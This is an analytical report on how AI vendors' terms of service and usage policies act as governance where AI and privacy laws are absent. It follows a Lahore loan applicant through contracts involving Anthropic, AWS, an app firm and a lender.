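# AI vendors' terms of service as governance where there is no AI or privacy law

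## What vendor terms are and where statutes are missing

The vendors that develop the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, let others use those models only under a contract. This is usually a standard text, the terms of service, which users accept by ticking a box or starting to use the product. The terms set out what users may not do with the model, what the vendor may do with their data, and how much the vendor will pay if something goes wrong.

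Most countries have no AI law of their own, and some have no general law on personal data either. If a lender or hospital in such a country wants to know whether it can use a chatbot to sort loan applicants or patients, the most specific written answer it finds will often be in a foreign vendor's terms of service.

### The documents

"Terms of service" refers to a set of documents. Anthropic lists about a dozen for its Claude models, and which of them apply depends on how someone gets access. A person with an individual account, free or paid, accepts the consumer terms. The commercial terms are both Anthropic's API terms and its standard enterprise agreement. They cover companies that build Claude into their own software through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another, and employers that buy Claude for their staff. A large customer of any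 vendor may negotiate a contract that adds to the standard terms or replaces them.

The usage policy lists forbidden uses and the extra conditions on risky ones. It gets its legal force from the other two documents. In its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), Anthropic calls the terms "a contract between you and Anthropic" and makes the policy part of them, under its older name of acceptable use policy. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* allow customers and their users to use the service only in compliance with the same policy. Lawyers call it incorporation by reference when a contract names another document and so makes it part of the contract.

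When a contract incorporates a vendor's usage policy, breaking the policy also breaches the contract. *Private Ordering and Generative AI* (Edwards, Szpotakowski and colleagues, 2024) places acceptable use policies among the "fuzzier" instruments, which are good for public relations but less enforceable than the main terms. That seems right for a policy that stands alone on a web page, which is why incorporation matters.

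Business customers also get a data processing agreement, which covers how the vendor may handle personal data on their behalf. Anthropic incorporates its version into the commercial terms by reference. Individual users get a privacy policy instead, and Edwards and colleagues caution that a privacy policy does not always count as a contract term in strict law. Anthropic has a separate privacy policy for people who do not use its products. Some products also have additional terms. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* override the general terms where the two conflict, and they require a business with a team or enterprise plan to tell its users that Anthropic's policies apply to them.

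Suppose a lender in Lahore uses an AI vendor's API to build a tool that summarises loan applications. By accepting the vendor's commercial terms, the lender has also accepted its usage policy and data processing agreement. The loan officers have probably read none of these, but the lender has promised that they will follow the usage policy. The applicant whose bank statements go into the model has not accepted any terms and may not know that the model exists. Affected persons are people like this applicant, whom an AI system affects even though they have never dealt with its vendor.

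### How a contract differs from a statute

A vendor writes its terms of service in private and they bind whoever accepts them, whereas a legislature makes statutes in public and they bind everyone within its jurisdiction. Legal scholars use the term "private ordering" for rules that private parties set through contracts, licences and policies. Standard terms are a contract of adhesion, which the vendor offers on a take-it-or-leave-it basis, so a person opening a personal account cannot negotiate individual clauses. The vendor can also change the terms later. Anthropic, for example, reserves the right to revise its consumer terms at its discretion and treats continued use after an update as acceptance, so a user who disagrees must stop using the service.

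For the applicant in Lahore, the most important question is who can invoke the rule. Under a typical data protection statute, a regulator can investigate the lender, and the applicant can complain about it. Under the principle of privity, a contract generally binds and benefits only its parties. So if the lender breaks Anthropic's usage policy, the applicant ordinarily has no claim under that policy. Anthropic could act if it found out. In *The New Social Contracts* (2024), Andrew Keane Woods, a law professor at the University of Arizona, describes contract law as mostly concerned with whether the parties entered a deal freely, with much less to offer on whether the deal is fair or harms outsiders.

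Privity has exceptions, and a contract can name outsiders who may rely on it. Anthropic's consumer terms let its affiliates, licensors, distributors and service providers invoke the clauses that limit liability.

Statutes and vendor terms also differ in their penalties. Comparitech's *AI legislation*, a survey of 178 countries by a commercial website, puts the top fines under the EU's AI Act at more than $40 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The top fine under South Korea's AI act is a little over $20,000. A user who breaks a vendor's terms may lose the account and may owe the vendor compensation. For a business that has built its product on the model, losing access could easily do more damage than the Korean fine. Vendors' liability to users is small. Anthropic, for example, caps its liability to a consumer at $100 or six months' fees, whichever is greater, where local law allows such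 a cap.

Contracts also rely on statutes. Anthropic's commercial terms require each side to obey the laws that apply to it, "including any applicable data privacy laws". That clause brings a long and detailed body of law into the contract for a customer in Germany, but little for the lender in Lahore.

### Counting the countries

Most countries now have a data protection statute. Graham Greenleaf, an Australian legal scholar, keeps one of the standard lists, which starts with Sweden's 1973 act. In *172 countries with data privacy laws*, Greenleaf (2025) counted 172 countries by March 2025, with an average of 5.4 added each year since 2020. UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, found such laws in 71% of countries at the end of 2021, up from 55% in 2015. MLex's *Once a global rarity, data protection laws 'becoming ubiquitous,' new research shows* gives that share as 137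 of 194 countries and explains that the UN defines both "country" and "privacy law" slightly differently from Greenleaf.

These totals depend heavily on definitions. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a trade body, listed 144 countries in early 2025, according to Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey, in *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*. Its next published total was 179 out of 240, according to Simpson, in *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory*. New laws cannot explain an increase of 35 at Greenleaf's pace, but the later total is for jurisdictions, which outnumber countries. Population may be a more useful measure. Simpson estimates that data protection laws cover over 6.6 billion people, about 80% of the world's population, which leaves roughly 1.6 billion without a comprehensive national law.

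Many of those people live in a few large countries. Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey named the United States, Pakistan, Bangladesh, Iran and Iraq as the most populous without a comprehensive national privacy law, and only Bangladesh has clearly adopted one since. UNCTAD reports that no small island developing state in the Pacific has a full data protection law in force. The United States does have privacy laws for particular sectors, and some states have their own. Most of the large models also come from the United States, so the companies whose terms fill the gap elsewhere wrote them in a country that lacks a comprehensive national privacy law too.

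Far fewer countries have a comprehensive AI law than a data protection law. In early 2026 Comparitech found comprehensive AI legislation in 33 of the 178 countries it reviewed. Of those, 27 are EU members that share a single act, and the other six include South Korea, Vietnam and Kazakhstan. Another 47 countries were working on a law. The United States had no federal AI statute. Brazil, which has a data protection law, had an AI bill that had passed the Senate in December 2024 but still needed a vote in the lower house.

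This count is less precise than Greenleaf's because "AI law" can mean very different things. El Salvador seems to be among the 33, although a member of its assembly complained that only one provision of its law deals with the ethical use of AI. Japan passed an AI Promotion Act in May 2025, but IAPP's *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker highlights and takeaways* calls it light-touch regulation that encourages companies to cooperate with the government. A count of laws that set binding limits on the use of a model could reasonably exclude both. The total also may not grow as fast as the privacy count did. When Vietnam's AI law took effect in March 2026, Arab News' *Brave new world* (2026) noted resistance to such rules from Washington and from domestic businesses and governments that feared for growth.

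### No statute, no regulator, or an exemption

A country may be missing from these lists, or be on them and still have no working statutory rule for a particular use of AI. Pakistan is missing from the privacy lists. Its ministry of information technology published a revised data protection bill in 2023, but parliament has not passed it. The bill largely mirrors the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), according to Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026). In August 2026, Khan's *Pakistan can no longer wait for personal data protection law* (2026) still argued for the bill's adoption, partly because a government inquiry had reportedly found that the details of 2.7 million citizens leaked from the national identity database between 2019 and 2023.

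Bangladesh has a data protection statute but, at last report, no regulator to enforce it. Its interim government issued a Personal Data Protection Ordinance in October 2025. Greenleaf and Al Razi explain in *Bangladesh's unconventional data privacy Ordinance* that nearly all of it took effect immediately, with the main exception being the sections on complaints and offences. Parliament adopted the ordinance in April 2026. A former government adviser said in Digibangla Tech's *Cyber Security Statute Strengthened* (2026) that legislators had dropped the criminal penalties for large-scale violations, and that the government still had to set up a National Data Authority. By the same account, the law makes it a crime to process children's data for AI training. That rule is more specific than those in many rich countries, but it is unclear who would have enforced it that spring.

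Other countries are in a similar position to Bangladesh. Simpson mentions that Indonesia and Ecuador only recently set up agencies to enforce their existing privacy statutes, and UNCTAD found that many countries with such laws lack the capacity to enforce them. The EU has a milder case. It adopted its AI Act in 2024, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

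Exemptions are easier to overlook, because the statute exists and the regulator may be competent. Comparitech found that 29 of the 33 countries with AI legislation make exceptions for the military, and 29 for the police. South Korea's act does not apply to AI used solely for national defence or national security. Vietnam has similar exclusions, and Hanoi is installing hundreds of cameras with real-time facial recognition. The remaining four countries need no exemption because their laws do not prohibit such systems. Even in a country with a modern AI statute, therefore, the vendor's usage policy may be the only text that forbids what a police force plans to do with a model.

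### What general law leaves open

These countries still have general laws that can apply to AI. Contract law determines whether a vendor's terms are enforceable. Tort law lets people sue over certain civil wrongs, such as negligence or defamation, even if they have no contract with whoever harmed them. Criminal law covers fraud, blackmail and breaking into computers, whether or not the culprit used AI. Constitutions limit what the state may do to people. Pakistan has all four kinds of law. Article 14 of its constitution protects dignity and the privacy of the home, and DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Pakistan* cites the Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act of 2016, which punishes the misuse of personal information.

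Older laws can also apply to the vendors' documents themselves. In *Why terms of service should be on your AI governance radar*, Andrews cites a February 2024 warning to AI companies from the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. The agency said that changing their terms without proper notice to use customers' data more freely could be unlawful.

General law is weaker because it mostly applies after the harm is done and in broad terms. Khan points out that criminal law responds after the wrong, whereas a data protection act would set out in advance what organisations may collect and how long they may keep it. Constitutional protection may also be weaker than it appears. Woods cites work by the legal scholar Orin Kerr on police access to cloud storage in the United States, where courts held in a range of cases that users had given up their reasonable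 expectation of privacy, the core of their protection against searches, by agreeing to a provider's terms of service.

Edwards and colleagues argued in 2024 that standard terms "may be the most pertinent form of governance out there". They were describing the whole world in an interim period, "pending the coming into force of new rules". In their view, democratic legislation should arguably control the risks of generative AI, because private ordering tends to serve the company that sets the terms. South Korea, Vietnam and Kazakhstan have since brought AI laws into force, which weakens the claim as a global statement, but it remains strong for the countries and uses that statutes don't cover. The claim is about relevance, however, and terms can be the most detailed rules that apply to the lender in Lahore while still doing very little for the applicant.

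The idea that a company's terms can amount to government predates generative AI and comes from the study of social media. In 1997 President Clinton promised an internet built on "a decentralized, contractual model of law", and American policy largely followed that model. Two decades later, legal scholars such as Kate Klonick, Evelyn Douek and Daphne Keller were showing that what people may say online depends in large part on the platforms' content rules, which users accept as a condition of the service. Woods adds that Meta, through Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has an ongoing contract with over 80 percent of Americans, which makes its terms something close to public law. Others built the archives that such work needs. ToSBack tracks changes in terms of service, a project at Princeton and Leuven collected about a million privacy policies, and CLAUDETTE uses machine learning to find unfair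 clauses in consumer contracts.

These scholars disagree about what is wrong with platform terms. Edwards and colleagues think the trouble starts with consent, because users do not read the terms, would struggle to understand them, and could not negotiate them anyway. Woods argues that Instagram's terms are now easy to read and that Americans are fine with them. He worries instead that a whole society has agreed by contract to private rule. His concern applies more readily to AI vendors, because clearer terms would not help a loan applicant who was never asked to agree to them. AI vendors' terms are also less well archived than those of platforms. When Edwards and colleagues began comparing AI terms in January 2023, they found almost no earlier work on the subject, and a public collection started in October 2023 held the documents of only 18 providers by spring 2024.

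## What usage policies forbid and require

Two of the largest vendors rewrote their usage policies in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on 12 November and runs to 17 pages in its downloadable version, according to Rijo's *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (2026). OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) followed on 20 November. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) and the French vendor Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025) are much shorter, at about a page each. China's DeepSeek (2026) lists what users may not do in its general terms of use. The sixth vendor, SpaceXSI (2026), is Elon Musk's xAI, which merged into SpaceX and has changed its name twice, most recently after President Trump called for the term "Super Intelligence", according to Chu's *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (2026).

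Vendors have never agreed on what belongs in a usage policy. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct restrictions. Klyman also pointed out that many developers train their models to be less likely to produce output that breaks the policy. The risks that Meta said it had trained Llama 2 to avoid, for example, matched the uses forbidden in the model's licence. Such training partly enforces some rules wherever the model is used. A model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent will refuse in Lahore as well as in Berlin. Training does much less to enforce a rule about what a loan officer must tell an applicant, because that conversation takes place outside the model.

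### Outright bans

All six vendors ban the sexual exploitation of children. This is a crime almost everywhere, so their bans add little to local law apart from details such as who counts as a child. Anthropic counts anyone under 18 as a child "regardless of jurisdiction", while DeepSeek's ban on chatbots that pose as minors refers to 18 or the minimum age in the user's country.

The rules on weapons go further beyond local law. Anthropic's customers may not use its models to "develop, produce, modify, design, or test weapons", and OpenAI's ban also covers buying and using weapons, including conventional ones. A licensed rifle maker in Pakistan could legally design a new rifle and still breach either contract by asking the model for help. Mistral AI has a similar ban. SpaceXSI names only biological and chemical weapons and weapons of mass destruction. Google and DeepSeek don't mention weapons,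 and would have to rely on their broader bans on illegal or dangerous activity.

Some bans cover things that are legal in most countries. Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek forbid pornographic content in general, while OpenAI and SpaceXSI focus on sexual content involving minors or real people who have not consented. OpenAI bans gambling for real money. Anthropic now bans sustained and needless cruelty towards its own models.

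All six also forbid illegal activity in general terms, which makes local law, good or bad, part of the contract. Where criticising the ruler is a crime, a user who drafts such criticism with a chatbot has, on a literal reading, broken the vendor's terms as well as the law. Anthropic partly offsets this by banning the use of its models to pick out content for a government to censor.

### Bans that stand in for privacy law

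In a country like Pakistan, the rules on surveillance probably add the most to existing law. Anthropic forbids tracking people without their consent "by monitoring their physical location, biometrics, movements, online activities" or contacts. The ban covers old data as well as live monitoring, and Anthropic gives facial recognition and predictive policing as examples. It also forbids scoring people's trustworthiness without telling them or getting their consent. OpenAI bans "real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces" and facial recognition databases that include people without their consent. Hanoi could not run its new facial recognition cameras on either company's models without a special agreement.

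Much of this wording closely follows Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which lists prohibited practices. Anthropic bans systems that use biometric data to infer someone's race, politics, union membership, religion or sexual orientation, the same list in the same order as the Act's. OpenAI's rules on reading emotions at work or school, and on predicting crime from someone's personality, are nearly as close. OpenAI's rules are also broader in places. The Act's ban on real-time biometric identification concerns the police and has exceptions, whereas OpenAI's applies to every customer unless OpenAI approves an exception. A company in Lahore that accepts these terms agrees to rules that closely match European law, though Pakistan's parliament never debated them.

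Other privacy clauses only work where there is already a privacy law. Google forbids using personal data or biometrics "without legally-required consent", which restricts little in a country whose law rarely requires consent. Its separate ban on tracking people without consent has no such qualifier and should apply anywhere. Anthropic's policy also has both kinds of clause. One forbids violating privacy rights "as defined by applicable privacy laws", and the next forbids collecting private information such as health data without permission, whatever the local law. Another clause forbids building profiles of people for sale, but only if the profile serves some other use that the policy prohibits, so it may well not cover a data broker who sells to ordinary advertisers.

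Consent is another weak point. Anthropic sensibly allows tracking that people have agreed to, and mentions fraud checks on a financial account. But a bank can get that agreement through a standard form, so the loan applicant in Lahore may have agreed only in the small print. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, specific and informed, while Anthropic's policy doesn't define consent.

The remaining vendors' policies offer less protection. SpaceXSI forbids violating people's privacy, stalking them, or publishing their private details, but has no specific rule on surveillance. DeepSeek only protects the "legal rights or interests of others" in general. Mistral AI has a single sentence on content that invades privacy, perhaps because the GDPR already binds it at home. Its policy also doesn't apply to its open-source models or to models that customers run on their own servers, so a police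 force that downloads one of Mistral's free models doesn't have to follow the policy.

### Conditions on decisions about people

Most vendors allow their models to help with decisions about loans, jobs or medical treatment, under certain conditions. Anthropic's are by far the most detailed. They apply to recommendations about an individual in 11 areas: law, medicine, finance, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education, access to healthcare, public benefits, and legal status or disputes. (Decisions in criminal justice, such as whom to arrest or how long to imprison them, are off limits altogether.)

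In these 11 areas, a qualified person must "meaningfully review" an AI recommendation before anyone acts on it or passes it on as advice. The reviewer needs the authority to change it, enough training or experience to judge it, and a licence if local law requires one for that work. The reviewer also remains responsible for the result. Someone must clearly tell the affected person that AI produced the recommendation, but need not say which model.

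Whether these duties apply to the lender in Lahore depends on what its tool produces. Anthropic exempts internal summaries that are not themselves the recommendation, so a tool that only condenses bank statements appears to be exempt. If the tool also rates the applicant's creditworthiness and the loan officer uses that rating, both duties apply. But a summary that opens with three missed payments could influence a busy loan officer about as much as a score would.

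The conditions also don't apply if the model applies a fixed rule, such as a minimum income, without exercising judgement. Anthropic waives human review for certain decisions that are wholly in the person's favour, such as an insurer paying a claim or an agency granting a benefit. Loans are not on that list, so the lender needs a human reviewer even to approve one.

Anthropic sets separate conditions for using Claude to control machines that could injure someone, from delivery robots to surgical instruments. A qualified person must be able to watch the machine and stop it at any time. Limits on things like speed and force must not depend on the model's output.

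The GDPR is an example of a statute that limits automated decisions. Article 22, as the EU adopted it in 2016, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A company can still automate such a decision if, for example, the person explicitly consents, but it must then let them request human intervention, give their side, and contest the outcome.

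Anthropic's rule is stricter than Article 22 of the GDPR in some ways. It requires human review before the decision, and the applicant can't waive that review by ticking a box. A European lender that relies on consent can decide automatically and review the decision only if the applicant complains. Anthropic also requires lenders to disclose their use of AI even when a human really makes the decision, in which case Article 22 doesn't apply.

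Anthropic's rule, however, gives the applicant far less than the GDPR does. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind a fully automated decision, while Anthropic's rule doesn't require anyone to explain a refusal or reconsider it. If the loan officer in Lahore approves every recommendation without reading it, the applicant will probably never find out, and ordinarily couldn't sue under the policy anyway. The lender can also escape Anthropic's conditions by switching to another vendor, whereas a statute applies whichever model the lender uses.

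Most of the other vendors require less than Anthropic does. OpenAI forbids the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review", and its list of areas is about as broad as Anthropic's. But it doesn't require the reviewer to have any particular qualification, or anyone to tell a loan applicant about the AI. Google requires only "human supervision", and only for automated decisions that do material harm to someone's rights, so an employee who monitors a dashboard of loan refusals might be enough. DeepSeek requires human review of any output used for important decisions about people, and makes the user solely liable for the consequences. Mistral AI has no rule on such decisions.

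SpaceXSI's rule forbids "high-stakes automated decisions" with no mention of a review that would make them acceptable, so it looks like the strictest. But the clause is in a list of ways of "not complying with laws or regulations", so a lender in a country with no law on automated decisions could argue that it doesn't apply. SpaceXSI and DeepSeek give the same seven examples of important decisions in the same order, from credit to medicine, which suggests that vendors borrow from each other or from a common source.

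### Professional advice and politics

The vendors are further apart on legal and medical advice. Anthropic requires a qualified reviewer and disclosure for personal advice, as it does for loan decisions, but exempts general explanations of a law or a disease. OpenAI requires people who build or offer tools for others to involve a licensed professional appropriately if the tool gives tailored advice "that requires a license". This rule again depends on local law, since it doesn't apply where a country doesn't license the profession. Mistral AI forbids unqualified people to use its products for professional advice, including "any form of health-related guidance", which read literally would cover a tip about sleep. DeepSeek mostly tells users not to treat its output as professional advice.

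Google's main policy forbids only misleading claims of expertise. Developers who use its Gemini models must also follow the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, which in its April 2025 version prohibited clinical practice and medical advice.

Vendors' products do not always fit these rules well. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) points out that, under OpenAI's service terms, its products are not intended for diagnosis or treatment. OpenAI nevertheless launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, and reported that over 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. Anthropic launched a healthcare product the same month and promoted it for jobs such as prior authorisation, in which an insurer decides whether to cover a treatment. Anthropic's position is easier to defend, since its policy allows this kind of work under conditions.

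OpenAI has the simplest rule on politics. It bans any use of its services for political campaigning or lobbying, even honest use. Anthropic concentrates on deception. It had found state media, propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude to run fake accounts and invented news sites, and its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that the company gathered its scattered rules on this into one section. Anthropic allows honest campaigning and has dropped its ban on targeting individual voters based on their personal data, as Rijo reports. A Pakistani party could now use Claude to write a different message for each voter. The policy's other privacy rules would still restrict how the party collected its data, but Pakistan has no data protection statute that would do so.

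| Vendor | Surveillance | Political campaigning | Legal or medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Bans tracking people without consent, including by facial recognition | Allows honest campaigning; bans fake personas and hidden sponsors | Requires qualified review and disclosure |
| OpenAI | Bans real-time biometric identification in public and many kinds of profiling | Bans it entirely | Requires a licensed professional for tools that give others licensed advice |
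| Google | Bans tracking people without consent | Bans only deceptive claims | Bans deceptive claims of expertise; separate API terms restrict medical use |
| SpaceXSI | Bans stalking, doxing and privacy violations, with no general surveillance rule | Has no specific rule | Has no general rule; users must obey regulations in fields such as finance |
| DeepSeek | Has no specific rule | Has no specific rule | Tells users not to treat output as professional advice |
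| Mistral AI | Bans content that invades privacy | Bans misinformation that undermines a political process | Bans advice without proper qualification |

### Commercial restrictions

Usage policies also protect the vendor's business. OpenAI's longest rule of this kind forbids using its models or their output to help train models "intended as alternatives to or substitutes for" its own. Customers may not copy its models' answers for this purpose, or use the models to grade a rival model's answers or filter its training data. The rule also covers those who supply such material without training a model themselves. Customers may still test and compare models.

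Anthropic requires permission to train any AI model on Claude's output, whether or not the model would compete with Claude. SpaceXSI forbids developing products that compete with it "directly or indirectly". DeepSeek expressly lets users train other models on its output, a technique called distillation.

A university in Lahore that wanted to train an Urdu chatbot on text generated by an existing model would need Anthropic's permission to use Claude. Whether OpenAI's policy allowed the project would depend on whether the chatbot was meant as an alternative to ChatGPT, which an Urdu chatbot for the general public could easily be. DeepSeek's terms would allow it as long as the project was otherwise legal and complied with them. For a country that wants its own AI industry, these clauses on training may matter more than the rules on surveillance.

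OpenAI defends its ban on using its output to train competing models by arguing that such training can pass on a model's abilities without its safeguards. This is a real concern, but it would apply to any capable model trained this way, whether or not it competes with OpenAI's. Because the ban covers only competing models and makes no exception for those with better safeguards, it fits a commercial motive better than a safety one.

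Anthropic's rules also prohibit customers from giving anyone access to Claude in violation of its list of supported regions. In a country that is not on the list, the policy can do little to govern how people use the model, because they are not supposed to be using it at all.

### Unclear rules for researchers

Davidson and colleagues studied how such terms affect academic research. In November 2025 they collected the terms of five vendors, the same as above except for Mistral AI. They listed every clause in Anthropic's terms, which were the most comprehensive, then added anything found only in the other vendors' terms. Of the 15 broad categories in their summary, only four appeared in all five sets of terms: illegal activity, violence and hatred, child safety, and abuse of the platform itself.

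Anthropic was the only vendor to cover all 15 categories, partly because the categories came from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own headings. The summary also records only whether a vendor has a rule, and it is sometimes wrong. For example, it gives Google no mark for privacy, although Google's policy already had rules on biometrics and tracking. The current terms of DeepSeek and xAI close two of the gaps that Davidson and colleagues found. DeepSeek had no condition for high-stakes decisions, and xAI had no specific rule against nonconsensual sexual images of real adults while users of its Grok chatbot were making thousands of them.

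The findings on research are less out of date. OpenAI bans predicting whether someone will commit a crime based solely on their traits or on profiling. Davidson and colleagues think this could stop researchers from using its models to study online warning signs of terrorism. Work on national security needs OpenAI's approval, but they found no direct link for requesting it. Anthropic's ban on systems that infer people's emotions could affect studies of mood on social media, although its policy allows aggregated or anonymised analysis. Psychologists often deceive participants during an experiment, for example by letting them think they are talking to a person. Several vendors' rules on impersonation seem to forbid this.

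Employers face these problems too. OpenAI bans the "evaluation or classification of individuals" based on things like personal traits, but it allows automation in employment with human review. An employer that uses OpenAI's models to rank job applicants and has a manager check the ranking complies with the second rule but arguably breaks the first. OpenAI presumably doesn't mean to forbid this, but an employer can't tell that from the text.

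Usage policies most clearly obstruct research on the safety of the models themselves. OpenAI forbids "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic and SpaceXSI forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards without permission. Vendors have good reason for such rules, since an attacker can always claim to be a researcher, but the rules also let a company decide who may look for faults in its product. Davidson and colleagues propose a standard "Research Use" addendum that would permit genuine research under ethical oversight. They did not interview any researchers, so it is unclear how many projects the current terms have stopped. Google's policy comes closest to what they want, since it lets Google make exceptions for scientific or educational reasons, but it doesn't explain how to apply for one.

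## How the rules pass from developer to reseller, app and end user

So far the lender in Lahore has bought access to a model directly from its vendor. A small lender is at least as likely to buy an app that another company has built on the model. Suppose a software firm in Karachi builds a loan-screening app on Claude, which it accesses through Bedrock, the AI service of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). The lender buys the app, the app gives an applicant a low score, and a loan officer refuses her the loan.

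### The app firm's two contracts

For Claude, AWS mostly runs the servers and collects the fees, though it looks like a reseller. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic itself sells its models on Bedrock, and anyone who uses one agrees to the August 2025 version of Anthropic's commercial terms. OpenAI has used a similar arrangement. Under the May 2025 version of its services agreement, a customer could sign the order form with a reseller, but the agreement was still with OpenAI. A newer version took effect in January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to companies' terms.

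The Karachi firm therefore has one contract with AWS and another with Anthropic. As in a direct purchase, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* incorporate the usage policy "by reference" and allow the firm and its "Users" to use Claude only if they comply with it. "Users" means the firm's "own customers and end users", which includes both the lender and its loan officers. Because the app rates creditworthiness, Anthropic requires qualified human review of its scores and disclosure to the applicant.

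In its Service Terms, AWS (2026) also requires customers to follow its Responsible AI Policy whenever they use AI on its platform, including other companies' models. In that policy, AWS (2025) lists "access to lending/credit" among the consequential decisions for which a customer must assess the risks and arrange appropriate human oversight and testing. The policy doesn't require anyone to tell the applicant about the AI. Anthropic requires Bedrock customers to comply with the cloud provider's policies, so a firm that skips AWS's risk assessment breaches its contracts with both companies.

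Another AWS service term requires customers that process the personal data of their users "or other identifiable individuals", such as the applicant, to give them "legally adequate privacy notices" and obtain "necessary consents". Like other clauses that depend on local privacy law, this one requires little in Pakistan, and the Karachi firm could probably comply without telling the applicant anything.

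### From the app firm to the lender

The Karachi firm can't pass its access to Claude on to the lender, because Anthropic bans resale without its approval and AWS bans resale of its services. Instead, the lender buys software under a contract that the firm writes. Anthropic's rules bind the lender only if that contract includes them.

Some vendors use a flow-down clause to pass their rules on to end users. A business licence from xAI obliges the customer to put an acceptable use policy into its own contracts with end users. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement instead had the customer promise not to "permit End Users to" violate OpenAI's policies, and let the customer decide how to stop them.

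Anthropic's commercial terms restrict what the lender may do with Claude but don't require the Karachi firm to put those restrictions in its own contract. The firm only has to warn its users that Claude's factual claims may be wrong and need checking. Anthropic's separate duty to tell users about the usage policy applies to team and enterprise plans, so it doesn't cover an app built through Bedrock.

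The firm still has good reason to copy the rules into its contract with the lender, because it answers for the lender's conduct either way. In its Customer Agreement, AWS (2026) treats whatever a customer allows or helps others to do with its services as the customer's own act. If the firm learns that a lender has caused a violation, it must suspend that lender's access immediately. Without a matching clause in the lender's contract, the firm might have to breach that contract to comply with AWS's terms.

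Anthropic's usage policy also addresses the lender directly. It "applies to anyone who submits inputs to Anthropic's products or services", including "the end users of products or services integrating Claude". That covers the loan officer who uploads a bank statement. But the officer has never agreed to anything with Anthropic, and a company can't bind people to terms they haven't agreed to. The clause is still useful to Anthropic because it leaves little doubt about whose conduct the Karachi firm has to answer for.

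It is less clear who has to carry out the human review. Anthropic places this duty on whoever makes a high-risk recommendation with its products, which could mean the firm whose app produces the score, the lender that acts on it, or both. Only the lender can do the review properly. The firm can require the loan officer to confirm each decision on screen, but it can't make the officer think about it. But only the firm has agreed to Anthropic's terms, so the rule depends heavily on what the firm puts in its contract with the lender.

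If the lender ignores the rule, Anthropic can act only against the Karachi firm. Anthropic may suspend the firm's access if it reasonably believes that any user is violating the usage policy, and it accepts no liability for the resulting losses. If the firm has 20 lenders as customers and one approves every score without reading it, the other 19 could lose their app. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement had a narrower first step for users with their own accounts. OpenAI could ask the customer to suspend the offending user, and could suspend the user itself if the customer failed to act promptly.

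Anthropic may also struggle to find out. Under its Service Specific Terms, selling Claude through Bedrock gives it no access to what customers store there. Anthropic can ask the Karachi firm how it uses the model, and the firm must cooperate with reasonable requests, but the lender has made no such promise to Anthropic.

### Who pays if the applicant sues

The contracts also allocate the cost of lawsuits through indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses from a claim. The Karachi firm must defend Anthropic against outsiders' claims related to its users' inputs, or to their "use of the Services in violation of the Usage Policy". If the applicant sued Anthropic for negligence because nobody had reviewed her score, the firm would have to pay for Anthropic's defence and any judgment against Anthropic, except to the extent that the claim arose from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful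 misconduct, lawbreaking or breach of the agreement. Anthropic's terms normally limit each side's liability to a year's fees, but the limit doesn't apply to indemnities.

AWS requires more of its customers, who must cover any third party's claim about their users' use of its services, even if nobody broke a rule. They must also pay AWS's hourly rates for the time its staff spend answering subpoenas in such cases. Under its May 2025 agreement, OpenAI required customers to cover any claim related to an app they had built on its models.

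Anthropic gives much narrower protection in return. It defends paying customers only against claims that their use of Claude, or its output, violates someone's intellectual property rights, which would not cover a claim over a refused loan. A careful firm would therefore ask the lender for an indemnity too, and if it got one, the lender would bear the cost of a bad loan decision. That is reasonable, since the lender controls the decision. But an indemnity only determines who pays for a successful claim, so it does not help an applicant who has no legal claim to bring.

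### Where the contracts stop

The table shows what each person or company has accepted, and who could act on a breach.

| Who | What they have accepted | Duty in loan decisions | Who can act on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| App firm in Karachi | Anthropic's commercial terms and usage policy | Qualified human review; telling the applicant about the AI | Anthropic |
| App firm in Karachi | AWS's customer agreement, service terms and Responsible AI Policy | Risk assessment, human oversight and testing | AWS |
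| Lender in Lahore | The app firm's contract | Whatever the app firm wrote into it | The app firm |
| Loan officer | The lender's employment contract and the app's user terms, if any | Whatever the lender instructs | The lender, and perhaps the app firm |
| Applicant | At most, the lender's application form | None | Not applicable |

Anthropic writes that its requirements for high-risk uses "are meant to protect individuals", and the applicant is one of those individuals. But she has no contract with Anthropic, AWS or the Karachi firm, and her application form is unlikely to mention any of them.

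If the lender had her upload her bank statements to the app or answer a chatbot's questions, she would be submitting inputs to Claude. Under Anthropic's usage policy, she would then count as a user and have to follow the policy. If she used the chatbot, she should at least learn that it was an AI, because Anthropic requires consumer-facing chatbots to disclose this. She still couldn't ordinarily enforce the policy against anyone.

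Her best argument in contract law would be the third-party beneficiary doctrine, an exception to privity. Many legal systems let an outsider enforce a contract that the parties made for the outsider's benefit. In life insurance, the classic example, the policyholder signs the contract and the surviving family claims the money. An outsider who would only happen to gain from a contract can't enforce it, so a café owner can't sue a developer for breaking its contract to build a stadium next door.

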